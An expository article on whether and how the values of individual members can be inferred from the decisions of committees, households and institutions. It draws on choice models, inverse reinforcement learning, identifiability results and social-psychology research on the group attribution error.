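# Attributing values to individuals from the observed behavior of teams and institutions

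## What would it mean to read a person's values from what their group did?

Attributing values to individuals from group behavior means inferring what a person cares about from what that person's household, committee, team or employer did. Economists try to do this when they use a family's spending to estimate what each adult wants. Political scientists try it with the decisions of courts and other committees, and machine learning researchers use recordings of several people or robots working together. Most people do it without any method, for example when they read that a board has closed a factory and form an opinion of one of the directors. An AI system with access to a firm's files could make similar inferences about the firm's staff. Here, "preference learner" means any person, statistical method or AI system that estimates values from observed behavior.

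The record, though, describes the group. *The Micro Economics of Group Behavior* (Chiappori and Ekeland, 2005) uses the term "black box" for a group observed only as a whole. A researcher can see what the group bought in total, but not what each person consumed or how its members reached their decision.

### A committee of three

Ana, Ben and Chloe sit on a committee that awards grants for a small foundation. The committee can fund only one of two applicants, a mobile clinic and a youth orchestra, and it chooses the clinic. An observer wants to know what each of the three cares about.

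The obvious guess is that all three care about health. But perhaps two of them outvoted the third, or the chair decided and the others let it go. To keep these possibilities apart it helps to have some notation. Each member i has a utility function u_i, which assigns a number to every option, with higher numbers for options that the member would favor more if the choice were hers alone. In the meeting each member takes some action a_i, such as casting a vote or staying silent. An aggregation rule F turns the three actions into the joint outcome y:

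y = F(a_Ana, a_Ben, a_Chloe)

F might be majority vote, unanimity or the chair's decision. It might also be an unwritten habit, in which case the observer has to guess F as well. Csaszar and Eklund (2026), in *Revisiting the Unitary Actor Assumption*, model firms in the same order, from members' utilities to the probabilities of their choices and then through a decision structure to the firm's choice. The observer has to work backward from y to the actions and then to the utilities, and can make a mistake at either step.

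How far the observer gets depends a good deal on what the foundation kept.

| Record | What the observer of the committee has |
|---|---|
| Outcomes alone | A list of the projects that won and lost in each round |
| Outcomes with rosters | The same list, with the names of those who sat in each round (one winter Ben was ill and Dev took his seat) |
| Each member's actions | How Ana, Ben and Chloe each voted on every application |
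| Actions with discussion | The votes, plus minutes or a recording of what the members said first |

A roster lets the observer compare rounds with Ben to rounds without him, so it helps only if the membership changes. A researcher studying a household learns little from knowing who lives there if the same people live there every week. Votes help more, because the observer no longer has to work backwards through F to find out who did what. But they don't show why each member voted that way. Minutes may supply reasons, though people in meetings speak to persuade, and a member may give the reason she expects to convince the others.

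### Value, intention, contribution, responsibility

Ordinary speech often mixes several questions about a person's part in a group decision. "Ben wanted the clinic" could mean that Ben cares about health, that he was trying to get the clinic funded, or that the clinic exists because of him. "Ben is to blame for the orchestra" adds a moral judgment. For a single vote, some of these claims can be true and others false.

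Suppose that in the spring vote Ben and Chloe voted for the clinic and Ana voted for the orchestra, which could not survive without the grant and disbanded in the summer. Ben loves music and would fund it ahead of almost anything else if the decision were his alone. He voted for the clinic because Chloe had promised him her vote for a music school in the autumn. Chloe has no strong feelings about either project, but the health charity that employs her had told her to back the clinic or lose her job.

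Ben values music. A value here is what a person would favor across situations if the choice were theirs, and psychologists use the word similarly. Schwartz (2022), in *Understanding values*, lists as one defining feature of values that they "transcend specific actions and situations". He adds that an act typically bears on more than one value, and that the trade-off among them guides the act. One vote is therefore weak evidence about a value, even when the voter is free and sincere. Ben's vote was tactical, and an observer who inferred his values directly from it would conclude the opposite of the truth.

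Ben intended to secure the music school. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Intention* (2009) distinguishes the intention with which someone acts from the effects they merely foresee. Its example is a man whose job is to pump water into a house and who keeps pumping after he learns that the water is poisoned. He knowingly poisons the people inside, but he neither intends nor desires their deaths. Ben's case is roughly similar, because he could see that the orchestra might fold but did not intend it to.

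Causal contribution is also a separate matter. With a vote of two to one, a switch by either Ben or Chloe would have saved the orchestra, so both contributed to its end and Ana did not. A unanimous vote is harder to assess because no single switch would have changed the result. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, handle such cases with a test that philosophers of law call NESS, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". Ben's and Chloe's votes together make a majority, and Ben's vote is necessary for that majority, so it counts as a cause even if Ana voted the same way. This test uses the votes and the rule F, but not the utilities.

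Braham and van Hees set three conditions for responsibility: the person chose autonomously, the person's conduct was a causal factor in the outcome, and the person had a reasonable opportunity to do otherwise. Ben meets all three, so he is responsible for the end of an orchestra that he would have liked to keep. Chloe's vote counted as much as his, but whether she is responsible depends on whether losing one's job is a reasonable alternative, and people will disagree about that. Braham and van Hees say they are concerned with accountability, meaning who may fairly face praise, blame or punishment for an outcome, and that they leave aside the appraisal of a person's character, values or goals. An observer could therefore judge correctly who is responsible for the orchestra's end without learning what Ben or Chloe cares about. In this example, Ana, who was outvoted, is the only member whose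 vote matched her values, if she voted sincerely.

### How a preference learner works for one person

The usual methods start from a much easier case. Take away the other two members and let Ana decide alone, many times, between clinics and orchestras of about the same kind. If she always chose what she liked best, a single choice would reveal her ranking. Real people waver, so most preference learners assume that better options are merely more likely. The common formula, which goes by the name of Boltzmann rationality, makes the probability that a person chooses option a

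P(a) ∝ exp(β u(a))

where the sign ∝ means "proportional to": the learner computes exp(β u(a)) for each option and divides by the total, so that the probabilities add up to one. When the results of a choice are uncertain, expected utility takes the place of u(a). The number β measures how consistently the person picks the better option. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she comes ever closer to choosing the best option every time. Say that Ana's utility is 1 for the clinic and 0 for the orchestra. With β = 1 she picks the clinic about 73% of the time, and with β = 3 about 95%.

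A preference learner uses the formula in reverse, to infer utilities from choices. For two options, the formula implies that the natural logarithm of the odds equals β times the difference in utility. If Ana chose the clinic 73 times in 100, the odds are 73 to 27 and their logarithm is close to 1, so β times the difference in utility is about 1.

Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that economists assume a person picks the best option each time, and that her choices look random because the observer can't see everything that influences her. Machine-learning researchers more often treat the randomness as error, or as something that her objective itself rewards. Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* that, for suitable settings of the noise, the economists' model and the model in which the objective rewards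 randomness predict exactly the same behavior, so no record of choices can distinguish them.

The formula remains standard in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains language models on people's comparisons of outputs. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) says that developers usually treat β as one fixed number for the overall noisiness of the feedback, which is a strong simplification. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) object that people depart from their best option in systematic ways, for instance when the wording of a choice sways them, and that random noise is a poor model of such errors. More fundamentally, they argue that people construct their preferences out of reasons and values, and that a single scale of utility leaves out much of what a word like "fairness" means to the person who uses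 it. A utility function at best summarizes what someone would choose. Nearly all the formal work on groups still relies on that summary, so its results concern values only as far as the summary is accurate.

Inverse reinforcement learning extends the method to decisions that affect later decisions. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced it in 2000 in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* as the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behavior. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation, and ordinary reinforcement learning searches for the behavior that collects the most reward over time. Suppose Ana has a budget for the whole year and turns down a decent clinic in January. She may dislike clinics, or she may be saving for a better one in June. A learner that scored each decision separately could not distinguish these explanations.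 Instead, the learner starts with a candidate reward function, computes how a person with that reward and budget would act across the year, and adjusts the reward until the predicted behavior matches Ana's as closely as possible. Kang's examples of the same task include workers choosing between job offers and physicians choosing treatments.

### Too little data, or the wrong kind

A preference learner can fail with Ana for two reasons. The first is too little data. If she had made only three decisions, her 73% could easily be 50% or 90%, and more decisions would fix that. The second is that her choices can't separate β from the utility gap. Her hundred choices showed only that the product of the two is about 1, which fits a gap of 1 with β = 1 and equally a gap of one half with β = 2. More choices of the same sort would only make the estimate of the product more precise.

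Econometricians say that such a quantity is not identifiable. A quantity is identifiable if unlimited, error-free data of the given kind would determine it uniquely. In *The Identification Zoo*, Lewbel (2018) asks whether we would know the quantity if we knew the whole population the data come from, and notes that this question logically precedes any estimation. Because more data of the same kind cannot fix a failure of identifiability, we need a different kind of data or a further assumption.

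Set identification falls between a unique answer and no answer: the data narrow a quantity to a range. Suppose Ana always applies the same limit, and clinics always apply for round sums. She funds every clinic that asks for 20,000 and refuses every one that asks for 30,000. Her limit lies somewhere between the two, and further observation won't narrow that range until a clinic asks for an amount inside it, such as 25,000.

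Some of these gaps are harmless. If the observer adds 10 to all of Ana's utilities, nothing she would do changes. The unknown scale matters more, because without it the observer cannot tell whether Ana cares about clinics more than Ben does. The unknown sign is the worst gap. If β may be negative, Ana's choices fit both the hypothesis that she loves clinics and the hypothesis that she hates them and reliably picks what she likes least. Nobody believes the second hypothesis, but the reasons to reject it come from outside the data. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that even a preference for simpler explanations does not rule it out.

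The ambiguity grows when decisions are made over time. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that several reward functions typically fit the data "even in the limit of infinite data". Rawat and Rust describe how to construct them. They start with any function h of the situation, such as a bonus for having money left in the budget. They then add the discounted expected value of h in the next situation to the reward for each action, and subtract the value of h in the present one. These terms cancel over time, so the best course of action stays the same, but they cancel only while the environment works as before. If the foundation changed how money carries over from month to month, two reward functions that had matched Ana's past equally well could predict different decisions. Watching her under both budget rules could therefore help tell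 them apart. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that observing behavior in two sufficiently different environments can determine the reward up to a constant.

Chiappori and Ekeland state the condition for groups as follows. Every combination of members' preferences and a way of deciding produces some pattern of group behavior, and identifiability holds if no two combinations produce the same pattern. They point out that consumer theory long ago established this for a group of one, because knowing what a person would buy at every price determines that person's preferences. Preferences here are a ranking, so the problem of scale does not arise. For the foundation's committee, the observer must ask whether a different trio, with other utilities and perhaps another F, would have funded the same projects in every round.

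## Why do a group's choices alone not show who wanted what?

Almost any record of the foundation's grants could have come from more than one trio. To see why, we can start with members whose utilities are known, work out how their group behaves, and then try to infer the utilities from that behavior. Csaszar and Eklund cover the step from members to group. Researchers in business strategy usually treat a firm as one actor with one set of aims, and Csaszar and Eklund wanted to derive those aims from the people who make the firm's decisions.

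### From the members to the group

Suppose that only Ana and Ben sit on the committee and that they approve or reject one project at a time. Each project has a quality x, which is negative if the project would do more harm than good. Ana's utility u_A(x) measures how much she favors approving the project over rejecting it. She judges imperfectly, so the model adds a random error to her utility, and she approves if the total is above zero. With the usual (logistic) distribution for the error, her probability of approving is

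s_A = 1 / (1 + exp(−u_A))

This is Boltzmann rationality for two options with β = 1, so at a utility of 0 she approves half the time.

Next the aggregation rule combines the two probabilities. Csaszar and Eklund concentrate on unanimity, where both members must approve, and on what they call polyarchy, where either member can approve a project alone. If the two members' errors are independent, the group approves with probability

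unanimity: s = s_A × s_B

either can approve: s = 1 − (1 − s_A)(1 − s_B)

The last step is to find the utility a single person would need in order to approve at that rate, s. This utility is the logarithm of the odds, ln(s / (1 − s)), and is called the organizational utility. The same steps work for any number of members and any rule that combines their probabilities into one.

For unanimity the algebra gives an organizational utility of

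−ln( exp(−u_A) + exp(−u_B) + exp(−u_A − u_B) )

The largest exponential dominates a sum like this, so the result lies close to the lowest of u_A, u_B and u_A + u_B, and never more than about 1.1 below it. When both members dislike a project, u_A + u_B is the lowest, and the group seems more hostile to the project than either member is. If either member can approve, the organizational utility lies close to the highest of the same three numbers. Neither rule produces an average of the members' utilities. Marketing researchers had used such averages, sometimes weighted by power, to model the choices of families and purchasing committees.

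A group can seem to have tastes that nobody in it has. Csaszar and Eklund imagine an academic department where one faction likes theorists, the other likes empiricists, and both must approve every appointment. The candidate most likely to be approved is near the middle, but has only about a 20% chance. An outsider might conclude that the professors prefer all-rounders and are hard to please.

Attitudes to risk are just as easy to misread. Suppose Ana's utility is u_A = 5 + x, Ben's is u_B = −5 + 3x, and their committee is offered a gamble that ends at either x = 10 or x = −10. Both utilities are linear, so both members are risk-neutral. Deciding alone, Ana would accept if the chance of the good result were at least 25%, and Ben would accept if it were at least about 58%. Csaszar and Eklund calculate that the group would require a 73% chance under unanimity but only 11% if either member can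 approve. Those figures assume that the group weighs the gamble as a single person with the organizational utility would. If Ana and Ben voted on the gamble instead, unanimity would require about 58%, Ben's own threshold. The organizational utility reproduces how often the group approves projects of known quality, but it is a less reliable guide to how the group handles uncertainty.

### One approval rate, many committees

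An observer may know only that a two-member body approves 25% of the projects of a certain kind, which corresponds to an organizational utility of ln(0.25 / 0.75), or −1.10. Csaszar and Eklund use this figure to illustrate unanimity between two undecided members, who each approve half the time, but it fits other pairs of members equally well.

| Who might be on the committee | Rule | Approval probabilities | Members' utilities |
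|---|---|---|---|
| Two undecided members | Unanimity | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 and 0 |
| An enthusiast and a skeptic | Unanimity | 0.99 and 0.253 | 4.60 and −1.09 |
| Two strong skeptics | Either can approve | 0.134 and 0.134 | −1.87 and −1.87 |

The strong skeptics each reject a project with probability 0.866, so the committee rejects three projects in four (0.866 × 0.866 ≈ 0.75). (The table stops at 0.99 because an enthusiast who approved everything would have infinite utility.) The members' average utility is 0 for the undecided pair, about 1.8 for the mixed pair and −1.87 for the skeptics, yet the committee behaves identically in all three cases. Other arrangements could also produce this behavior. Ana might decide alone and approve a quarter of the projects, in which case Ben could want anything. Or the two might read the same briefing and make the same mistakes, so that they always vote alike.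 Each would then approve 25% of the time under either of the two rules.

Knowing the decision rule limits each member's utility to a range, which is a case of set identification. Under unanimity, the committee cannot approve more often than either member does, so each member must approve at least 25% of the time and have a utility of at least −1.10. If either member can approve alone, each approves at most 25% of the time and has a utility of at most −1.10. Without the rule, the observer does not know whether −1.10 is the lower or the upper limit.

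The observer might be able to learn the rule from other groups, which is roughly the idea behind the social decision schemes that James Davis proposed in 1973. A scheme lists every way members' initial preferences can divide and gives the probability of each group choice for each division. Emamgholizadeh, Delić and Ricci (2023), in *Predicting Group Choices from Group Profiles*, built on this theory with data from 282 people in 79 groups choosing a travel destination together. Their model learned how members' ratings related to the final choice. It predicted the choices of new groups better than fixed formulas such as the average rating, and better than people who guessed after seeing the members' preferences.

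All of this requires the members' preferences as an input. The group's choices are not enough to recover those preferences, even when the scheme is known perfectly. Three members can divide over the clinic and the orchestra in four ways (3–0, 2–1, 1–2 and 0–3), but the record of outcomes supplies only one number, the share of rounds that the clinic won. Even knowing that the division was 2–1 would not identify which two members preferred the clinic.

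### Variation across projects

The observer can learn more if the projects differ in quality and she can see the approval rate at each level of x. Suppose she knows that the rule is unanimity and assumes that both utilities are straight lines. If the utilities are the earlier pair, 5 + x and −5 + 3x, a plot of the log-odds of approval against x has three nearly straight stretches with smooth bends between them. The slope is about 4 below x = −5, about 3 between −5 and 5, and about 1 above 5. Since 4 is the sum of 3 and 1, the members' slopes must be 3 and 1. Extending the corresponding stretches to x = 0 gives −5 and 5, so she recovers both utilities from joint outcomes alone. Within this model, the method fails only if neither member cares about x, because the approval rate is then the same at every x and she has only a single number to work with.

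It takes a great deal of data, though. At x = 6 this committee rejects about one project in 50,000, and at x = −6 it almost never approves one, so two of the three slopes would be undetectable in any real archive. Members with gentler slopes would be easier to study.

Economists call this situation partial observability. *Identification in multivariate partial observability probit* (Poirier 2014) recounts Poirier's 1980 model, in which the researcher sees only the product of two yes-or-no decisions, and extends it to more than two. (Probit models use normally distributed errors instead of logistic ones.) *The Cost of Partial Observability in the Bivariate Probit Model* (Ho 1982) uses a two-member committee under unanimity as its running example. Ho compared the precision of the estimates when the researcher sees both votes, only one member's vote, the name of one member who cast a veto, or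 only the joint result. The estimates were by far the least precise with the joint result alone, and the first extra piece of information usually helped the most. If a foundation keeps no record of votes, a note of who blocked each rejected project might therefore improve the estimates considerably.

Ho also found that the model breaks down if the two members are identical, and that estimates are very imprecise if they are nearly identical. Under unanimity, this happens because if Ana and Ben have the same utility, raising hers slightly and lowering his by the same amount barely changes the product of their probabilities, so the difference is hard to detect in the data.

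The assumption that utilities are straight lines also matters more than it seems to. If the observer allows utilities of any shape, each of three different committees could produce any approval curve s(x) she sees. Under unanimity, the curve could come from two identical members who each approve with probability √s(x), or from one member who approves with probability s(x) and a colleague who approves everything. If either member's approval is enough, it could come from two members who each approve with probability 1 − √(1 − s(x)).

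In *Unreliable Inferences About Unobserved Processes*, Rainey and Jackson (2017) simulated cases where the same variable influences two decisions and the researcher sees only their joint outcome. Small, unavoidable errors in the assumed formula produced substantial bias, even in large samples. The same errors did little or no harm when the researcher could see both decisions. Utilities inferred from joint outcomes by assuming straight-line relationships may therefore be substantially biased even if that assumption is only slightly wrong.

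### Whose utility is whose?

Suppose the observer has unlimited data, the right rule and the right shape. She knows that one member's utility is 5 + x and the other's is −5 + 3x, but she cannot tell which is Ana's. Under unanimity the approval rate is s_A × s_B, which equals s_B × s_A, so it would be the same at every x if Ana and Ben exchanged utilities. The same is true of any rule that treats members alike, including majority vote. With three members, there are six ways to match three different utilities to the names, and all six fit the data equally well.

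A decision rule that treats members unequally solves part of the problem. If a project needs the consent of Chloe, the chair, and at least one other member, Chloe's utility affects the outcomes differently from Ana's and Ben's. The observer may then be able to pick out Chloe's utility, but still can't tell which of the other two is Ana's and which is Ben's.

To separate the parties' preferences, researchers usually rely on a variable that they believe affects only one party. *Who presents and where?* (2020) studies research seminars in American economics departments, where a talk takes place only if the department invites the speaker and the speaker accepts. The data contain only the talks that took place. The study assumes that a speaker's age influences acceptance but not the invitation, and therefore attributes any separate effect of age to the speaker. *Difference-in-Differences with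 a Misclassified Treatment* (2022) also requires a variable that enters only one of two equations. According to the documentation for the statistics program Stata, a bivariate probit model with partial observability may not be identified if both equations contain the same variables.

Such variables are easier to find when the parties have different roles. Przeworski and Vreeland (2002), in *A Statistical Model of Bilateral Cooperation*, estimate how willing governments and the International Monetary Fund each are to enter an agreement, using data on whether they have one. A government and a lender plausibly respond to different things, but two committee members who read the same applications may not. They might if, for example, some clinics would open on Ben's street and Ana lives elsewhere, but the observer would also have to be sure that Ana does not care about Ben's street, which she can't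 learn from the grant records. Households pose a similar problem, and Chiappori and Ekeland show that the members' preferences can't be determined from spending totals alone. A list of individual votes would show how each member voted, but the votes could still be ambiguous if members respond to one another.

### Any pattern of majorities

A richer set of decisions might help. Suppose the full committee of Ana, Ben and Chloe compares every pair of options by majority vote instead of approving projects one at a time. The clinic beats the orchestra, the orchestra beats a community garden, and the garden beats the clinic. An observer might suspect that somebody on the committee is confused.

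A group's majority choices can form a cycle even when every member ranks the options consistently. McGarvey (1953), in *A Theorem on the Construction of Voting Paradoxes*, proved that for any pattern of pairwise results, some set of voters with consistent rankings would produce it by majority vote. *Manipulation Can Be Hard in Tractable Voting Systems Even for Constant-Sized Coalitions* (2011) spells out the construction, which uses two voters for each pair of options. Both voters rank the intended winner directly above the intended loser. One puts all the other options below these two, and the other puts them above, in reverse order. The two voters agree about the chosen pair and cancel each other out on every other pair. A three-way cycle has three pairs, so the construction uses six voters.

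| Result to produce | One voter's ranking, best first | The other voter's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic beats orchestra | Clinic, orchestra, garden | Garden, clinic, orchestra |
| Orchestra beats garden | Orchestra, garden, clinic | Clinic, orchestra, garden |
| Garden beats clinic | Garden, clinic, orchestra | Orchestra, garden, clinic |

Each result has a majority of four votes to two. Every ranking appears twice, so three voters, one with each ranking, are enough to produce the same cycle by two votes to one. This smaller example is the paradox that Condorcet published in 1785.

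If the observer knows that there are exactly three voters, she can work out their three rankings from the cycle. No ranking can agree with more than two of the three results, and each result needs two supporters, so each voter must agree with exactly two. *Tournaments determined by three and five voters* (Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan, 2026) shows that in any such cycle each voter dissents from a different result. But the observer cannot tell who holds which ranking, because all six assignments fit.

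An orderly result reveals less about the members' rankings than a cycle does. Suppose the clinic beats both rivals and the orchestra beats the garden. Three members can rank the three options in 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 ways. Twelve of these produce a cycle, and the rest divide evenly among the six orderly patterns, so 34 fit what the observer saw. In one of them, Ana ranks the garden first and the clinic last, the opposite of the committee's order, and Ben and Chloe outvote her every time. If the size of the group is also unknown, the number of possibilities is unlimited, because adding two voters whose rankings are opposite to each other leaves every margin unchanged.

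The number of voters McGarvey's method needs grows quickly with the number of options. Eight options make 28 pairs and require 56 voters. A small committee can't produce every pattern on a long list. Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan report that three voters can produce any pattern on up to seven options but can't produce one pattern on eight. For five voters, the shortest list with an impossible pattern has between 13 and 22 options, and their companion paper, *Tournaments not inducible by five voters* (2026), gives examples with 22. An observer who found an impossible pattern in the foundation's files would learn that her assumptions were wrong, perhaps because the members changed their minds between votes or traded favors, but she still wouldn't know what Ana wanted.

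### A similar problem in one person

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a related difficulty for a single individual. The paper assumes an observer who knows what the person would do in every situation and is looking for the person's reward function, R. The observed behavior is p(R), where p is a planner that turns the reward into actions and contains all the person's biases and mistakes.

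Without assumptions about p, any reward function fits the observed behavior, because the planner could ignore the reward and always output that behavior. Preferring simpler explanations does not solve this problem. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward together, and by that measure some absurd explanations are among the simplest. One is that the person wants nothing and acts from fixed habit, and another is that she wants exactly whatever she does and does it perfectly. Each requires little more than a description of the behavior. A believable explanation must also specify how strong each bias is, for instance why an irrelevant number sways what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Every believable explanation also has a reversed version of about the same length,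 so simplicity cannot settle whether Ana loves clinics or hates them.

These results depend on the programming language, since a contrived language could make the right answer short. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the absurd explanations are short in any language that can express a few basic operations briefly. They conjecture that the believable account is longer, and support this with informal arguments.

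The comparison with groups is only an analogy, because the theorem concerns one agent. The aggregation rule corresponds to the planner and the members' utilities to the reward, and in both cases the observer sees what two unknowns produce together. The absurd explanations also have counterparts. Perhaps a letter from the foundation's late founder dictates every grant, and the members' wishes make no difference. Or perhaps every member wants exactly what the committee chooses, which is the simplest explanation and also the obvious guess about the clinic. The observer of a group has one advantage, because the foundation may have written its voting rule into its bylaws, while nobody can look up a person's planner. But each member also has a planner, so Armstrong and Mindermann's problem remains for Ana, Ben and Chloe even if the bylaws state the rule.

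People judge one another's wishes and mistakes all the time, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behavior, and that people could not have learned these assumptions from observation alone.

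## What do people infer about members from a group's decision?

Someone who reads that the foundation funded a clinic will probably assume its committee members care about health. Scott Allison and David Messick named this the group attribution error in 1985. The University of Richmond's *Psychological Phenomena Discovered by Scott T. Allison's Research Lab, 1985* (2021) defines it as overlooking how much the decision rule shapes a group's decision, and so assuming the decision reflects the members' attitudes.

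Inferring members' values from a group's decision isn't always an error. Many different trios could have chosen the clinic, but some are more likely than others. To see where people go wrong, we need to know what a careful observer would conclude.

### How much a majority decision is worth

Suppose the observer knows nothing about Ana, Ben and Chloe beforehand, so she gives each an even chance of favoring the clinic over the orchestra, independently of the other two. She also assumes that they vote sincerely and that the majority wins. The three can then vote in eight equally likely ways. The clinic wins in four of them, and Ana favors it in three of those four. If the observer learns only that the clinic won, she should therefore raise her probability that Ana favors it from 50% to 75%.

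Bayes' rule gives the same answer in a form that works for other decision rules too. The observer multiplies her prior odds by a likelihood ratio:

odds that Ana favors the clinic = prior odds × P(clinic wins | Ana favors it) / P(clinic wins | Ana opposes it)

If Ana favors the clinic, it needs only one of the other two votes, which has a probability of 3/4. If she opposes it, it needs both, which has a probability of 1/4. Approval is therefore three times as likely if she favors the clinic, so even odds that she does become 3 to 1. In a larger group, each member makes less difference to the result, so the decision is weaker evidence of what any one member favors. On the same assumptions, a majority decision raises the probability that a given member favored it to about 64% in a group of nine and 54% in a group of 101.

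If Chloe instead decides alone as chair, the clinic wins whenever she wants it, whatever Ana thinks. The likelihood ratio for Ana is therefore 1, and the probability that Ana wanted the clinic stays at 50%. An observer who knows that a chair decided, but not who the chair was, should assign each member a 67% probability of having wanted the clinic, the average of 100%, 50% and 50%.

| What the observer learns | Probability that Ana favors the clinic |
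|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% |
| The clinic won by majority vote | 75% |
| The clinic won by two votes to one | 67% |
| The clinic won, and unanimity was required | 100% |
| The clinic lost, and unanimity was required | 43% |
| Chloe chose the clinic alone | 50% |

These figures assume that the members' tastes are unrelated. Suppose instead that the foundation recruits either mostly from hospitals or mostly from concert halls, and the observer doesn't know which. Each member has an 80% chance of favoring the clinic in the first case and a 20% chance in the second. A majority for the clinic then raises Ana's probability to 84%, because it is also evidence about where the foundation recruits. If Chloe decides alone, her choice of the clinic still raises it to 68%. So a leader's choice can be evidence about the followers, but only to the extent that we have reason to think the leader and followers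 are alike.

Insincere votes weaken the inference. If a member's vote matches her values only 80% of the time, the 75% in the table falls to 65%. Ben's vote, which he traded for a music school, is one that didn't match his values.

Once the observer knows how many members voted for the clinic, she learns nothing more about Ana from whether it won. If two of the three members voted for it, there is a 67% chance that Ana was one of them, even if the bylaws require unanimity and the clinic loses.

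### The same votes with a different result

Psychologists have used this last point to test for the error. Corneille, Yzerbyt and colleagues describe the typical experiment in *Threat and the Group Attribution Error*. Participants read that 57% of a group supported a proposal. Some read that 50% was enough, so the proposal passed, while others read that it needed 67%, so it failed. Everyone then estimates the attitude of a typical member. Support was the same in both versions, so the estimates should be too, but participants generally rate the typical member as more favorable to the proposal if it passed.

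In their own version of the study, published in 2001, Corneille and colleagues had Belgian students read about the local members of the Front National, a French far-right party, in an invented town. The members had voted on whether their councilors should support spending a budget surplus on night security patrols. On a scale from 1 (very unfavorable to the patrols) to 9 (very favorable), the students rated the typical member's attitude at 6.70 if the proposal passed and 5.63 if it failed.

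An arbitrary cutoff can also affect how people judge a single person. *Self-Serving Outcome-Biases in Trait Judgments About the Self* (Allison, Uhles and colleagues, 2006) recounts a study by Diane Mackie and others in which a teacher answered 70% of the questions correctly on each of two competency tests. The pass mark was 65% for one test and 75% for the other. Participants judged her competent on the test she passed and incompetent on the one she failed, although they saw both scores and knew that the change in the pass mark was arbitrary. This makes it less convincing to defend the students by saying that the rule itself carries information, perhaps because a party demands two thirds only for proposals that it knows to be divisive.

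Outside the laboratory, people often don't have the vote tally and may misremember it in the winner's favor. *The Belief in Majority Determination of Group Decision Outcomes* (Allison, 1995) reports people's estimates of Bill Clinton's share of the vote in the 1992 American presidential election, which he won with 43% against two main rivals. The average estimate was 51.8% shortly after the election and 56.8% seven months later. Guessing that the winner had a majority is sensible for someone who has forgotten the figure if only two candidates ran, but it isn't safe in a three-way race, and here it led people to credit Clinton with a majority he didn't have.

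The error can also influence what people do. In Allison and Kerr's (1994) *Group Correspondence Biases and the Provision of Public-Goods*, participants joined a group that had earlier tried to provide a shared benefit, which required a minimum number of contributors. The same number of people had contributed in every group, but the minimum differed, so some groups had succeeded and others had failed. Participants judged the successful groups more cooperative and more competent, and they tended to cooperate more in later rounds if their own group had succeeded. If enough members respond that way, a group with a low minimum could become as cooperative as people wrongly believed it to be.

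### When the rule changes between two votes

Suppose the foundation's three-member committee approves a clinic's application by two votes to one in the spring, when a majority is enough. The clinic applies again in the autumn and all three members vote as before, but the bylaws now require unanimity, so the application fails. A newspaper might well report that the foundation has become less supportive of health care.

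In 1987, Mackie and Allison studied a mistake they called the illusion of attitude change. According to the University of Richmond's list, people compare two of a group's decisions and conclude that attitudes have shifted, overlooking that the group used a different rule each time.

An observer who takes the rules into account can learn more from the two results together than from either alone. If nobody has changed their mind, a clinic that wins by majority and loses under unanimity must have exactly two supporters. The observer can work out this tally without seeing the votes, though she can't tell who the dissenter is. But she has to assume that attitudes stayed the same, because the results would be identical if one of the clinic's supporters had lost interest between spring and autumn.

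### Leaders, opponents and oneself

Allison and Messick also tested decisions made by one person. In an experiment that Corneille and colleagues summarize, participants read that the American president, the Dutch prime minister or the head of the Soviet Union had either established or cut off diplomatic relations with a foreign country. Participants then estimated how a typical citizen of the leader's country felt about the foreign country. They inferred warmer feelings when the leader had established relations, and the effect was much stronger for the Soviet Union than for the United States or the Netherlands.

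It is reasonable to infer something about citizens from their leader, as with Chloe and a committee recruited from hospitals. But an elected leader needs the support of many citizens, so the inference should, if anything, be stronger for the United States and the Netherlands than for the Soviet Union. Allison and Messick first suggested that participants expected Soviet citizens to agree with their leader more than Americans agree with theirs. A follow-up study did not support this, and they proposed instead that people see foreigners as more alike than their compatriots. Corneille and colleagues object that the Dutch were foreigners too. They think the Soviet Union stood out because Americans felt threatened by it.

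Their experiment on the Front National tested that idea. Half the students read that 40% of the town supported the party and that the vote would probably affect the town's future. The others read that only 4% supported it and that the vote would probably make no difference.

| Support for the party in the town | Typical member's attitude if the proposal passed | If it failed |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 7.18 | 5.34 |
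| 4% | 6.12 | 5.93 |

The result of the vote moved students' estimates by 1.84 points, or about one and a half standard deviations, for the strong party, but made no detectable difference for the weak party. Students also thought the members of the strong party agreed more about how to spend the money. Each of the four groups had only 16 students, so the exact effect sizes are uncertain, and the two descriptions differ in the party's size as well as in the threat it posed.

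A second experiment asked which of two plans a typical member preferred, the patrols or a propaganda campaign in the local secondary school. The students again read that 57% had supported the patrols, but they were told nothing about support for the campaign. Those who read about the strong party leaned toward the patrols if the patrols had passed (5.93 on a scale where 5 is neutral) and toward the campaign if they had failed (4.27). Corneille and colleagues conclude that threatened observers want to see the group as united, so they attribute to its members a preference they have no evidence for. The difference between the two averages is statistically significant. The lean toward the campaign is less certain, because the 15 students' answers varied widely and their average is not reliably below 5.

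These results are hard to reconcile with an earlier study by Allison and others, in which the error was strong when the decision had little personal relevance to participants and disappeared when it was highly relevant. A strong party is presumably more relevant than a weak one. Corneille and colleagues speculate that people reason more carefully when a decision affects their interests and less carefully when it offends their values. People may therefore judge a director less carefully when a factory closure has outraged them than when the director's decision has affected only their savings.

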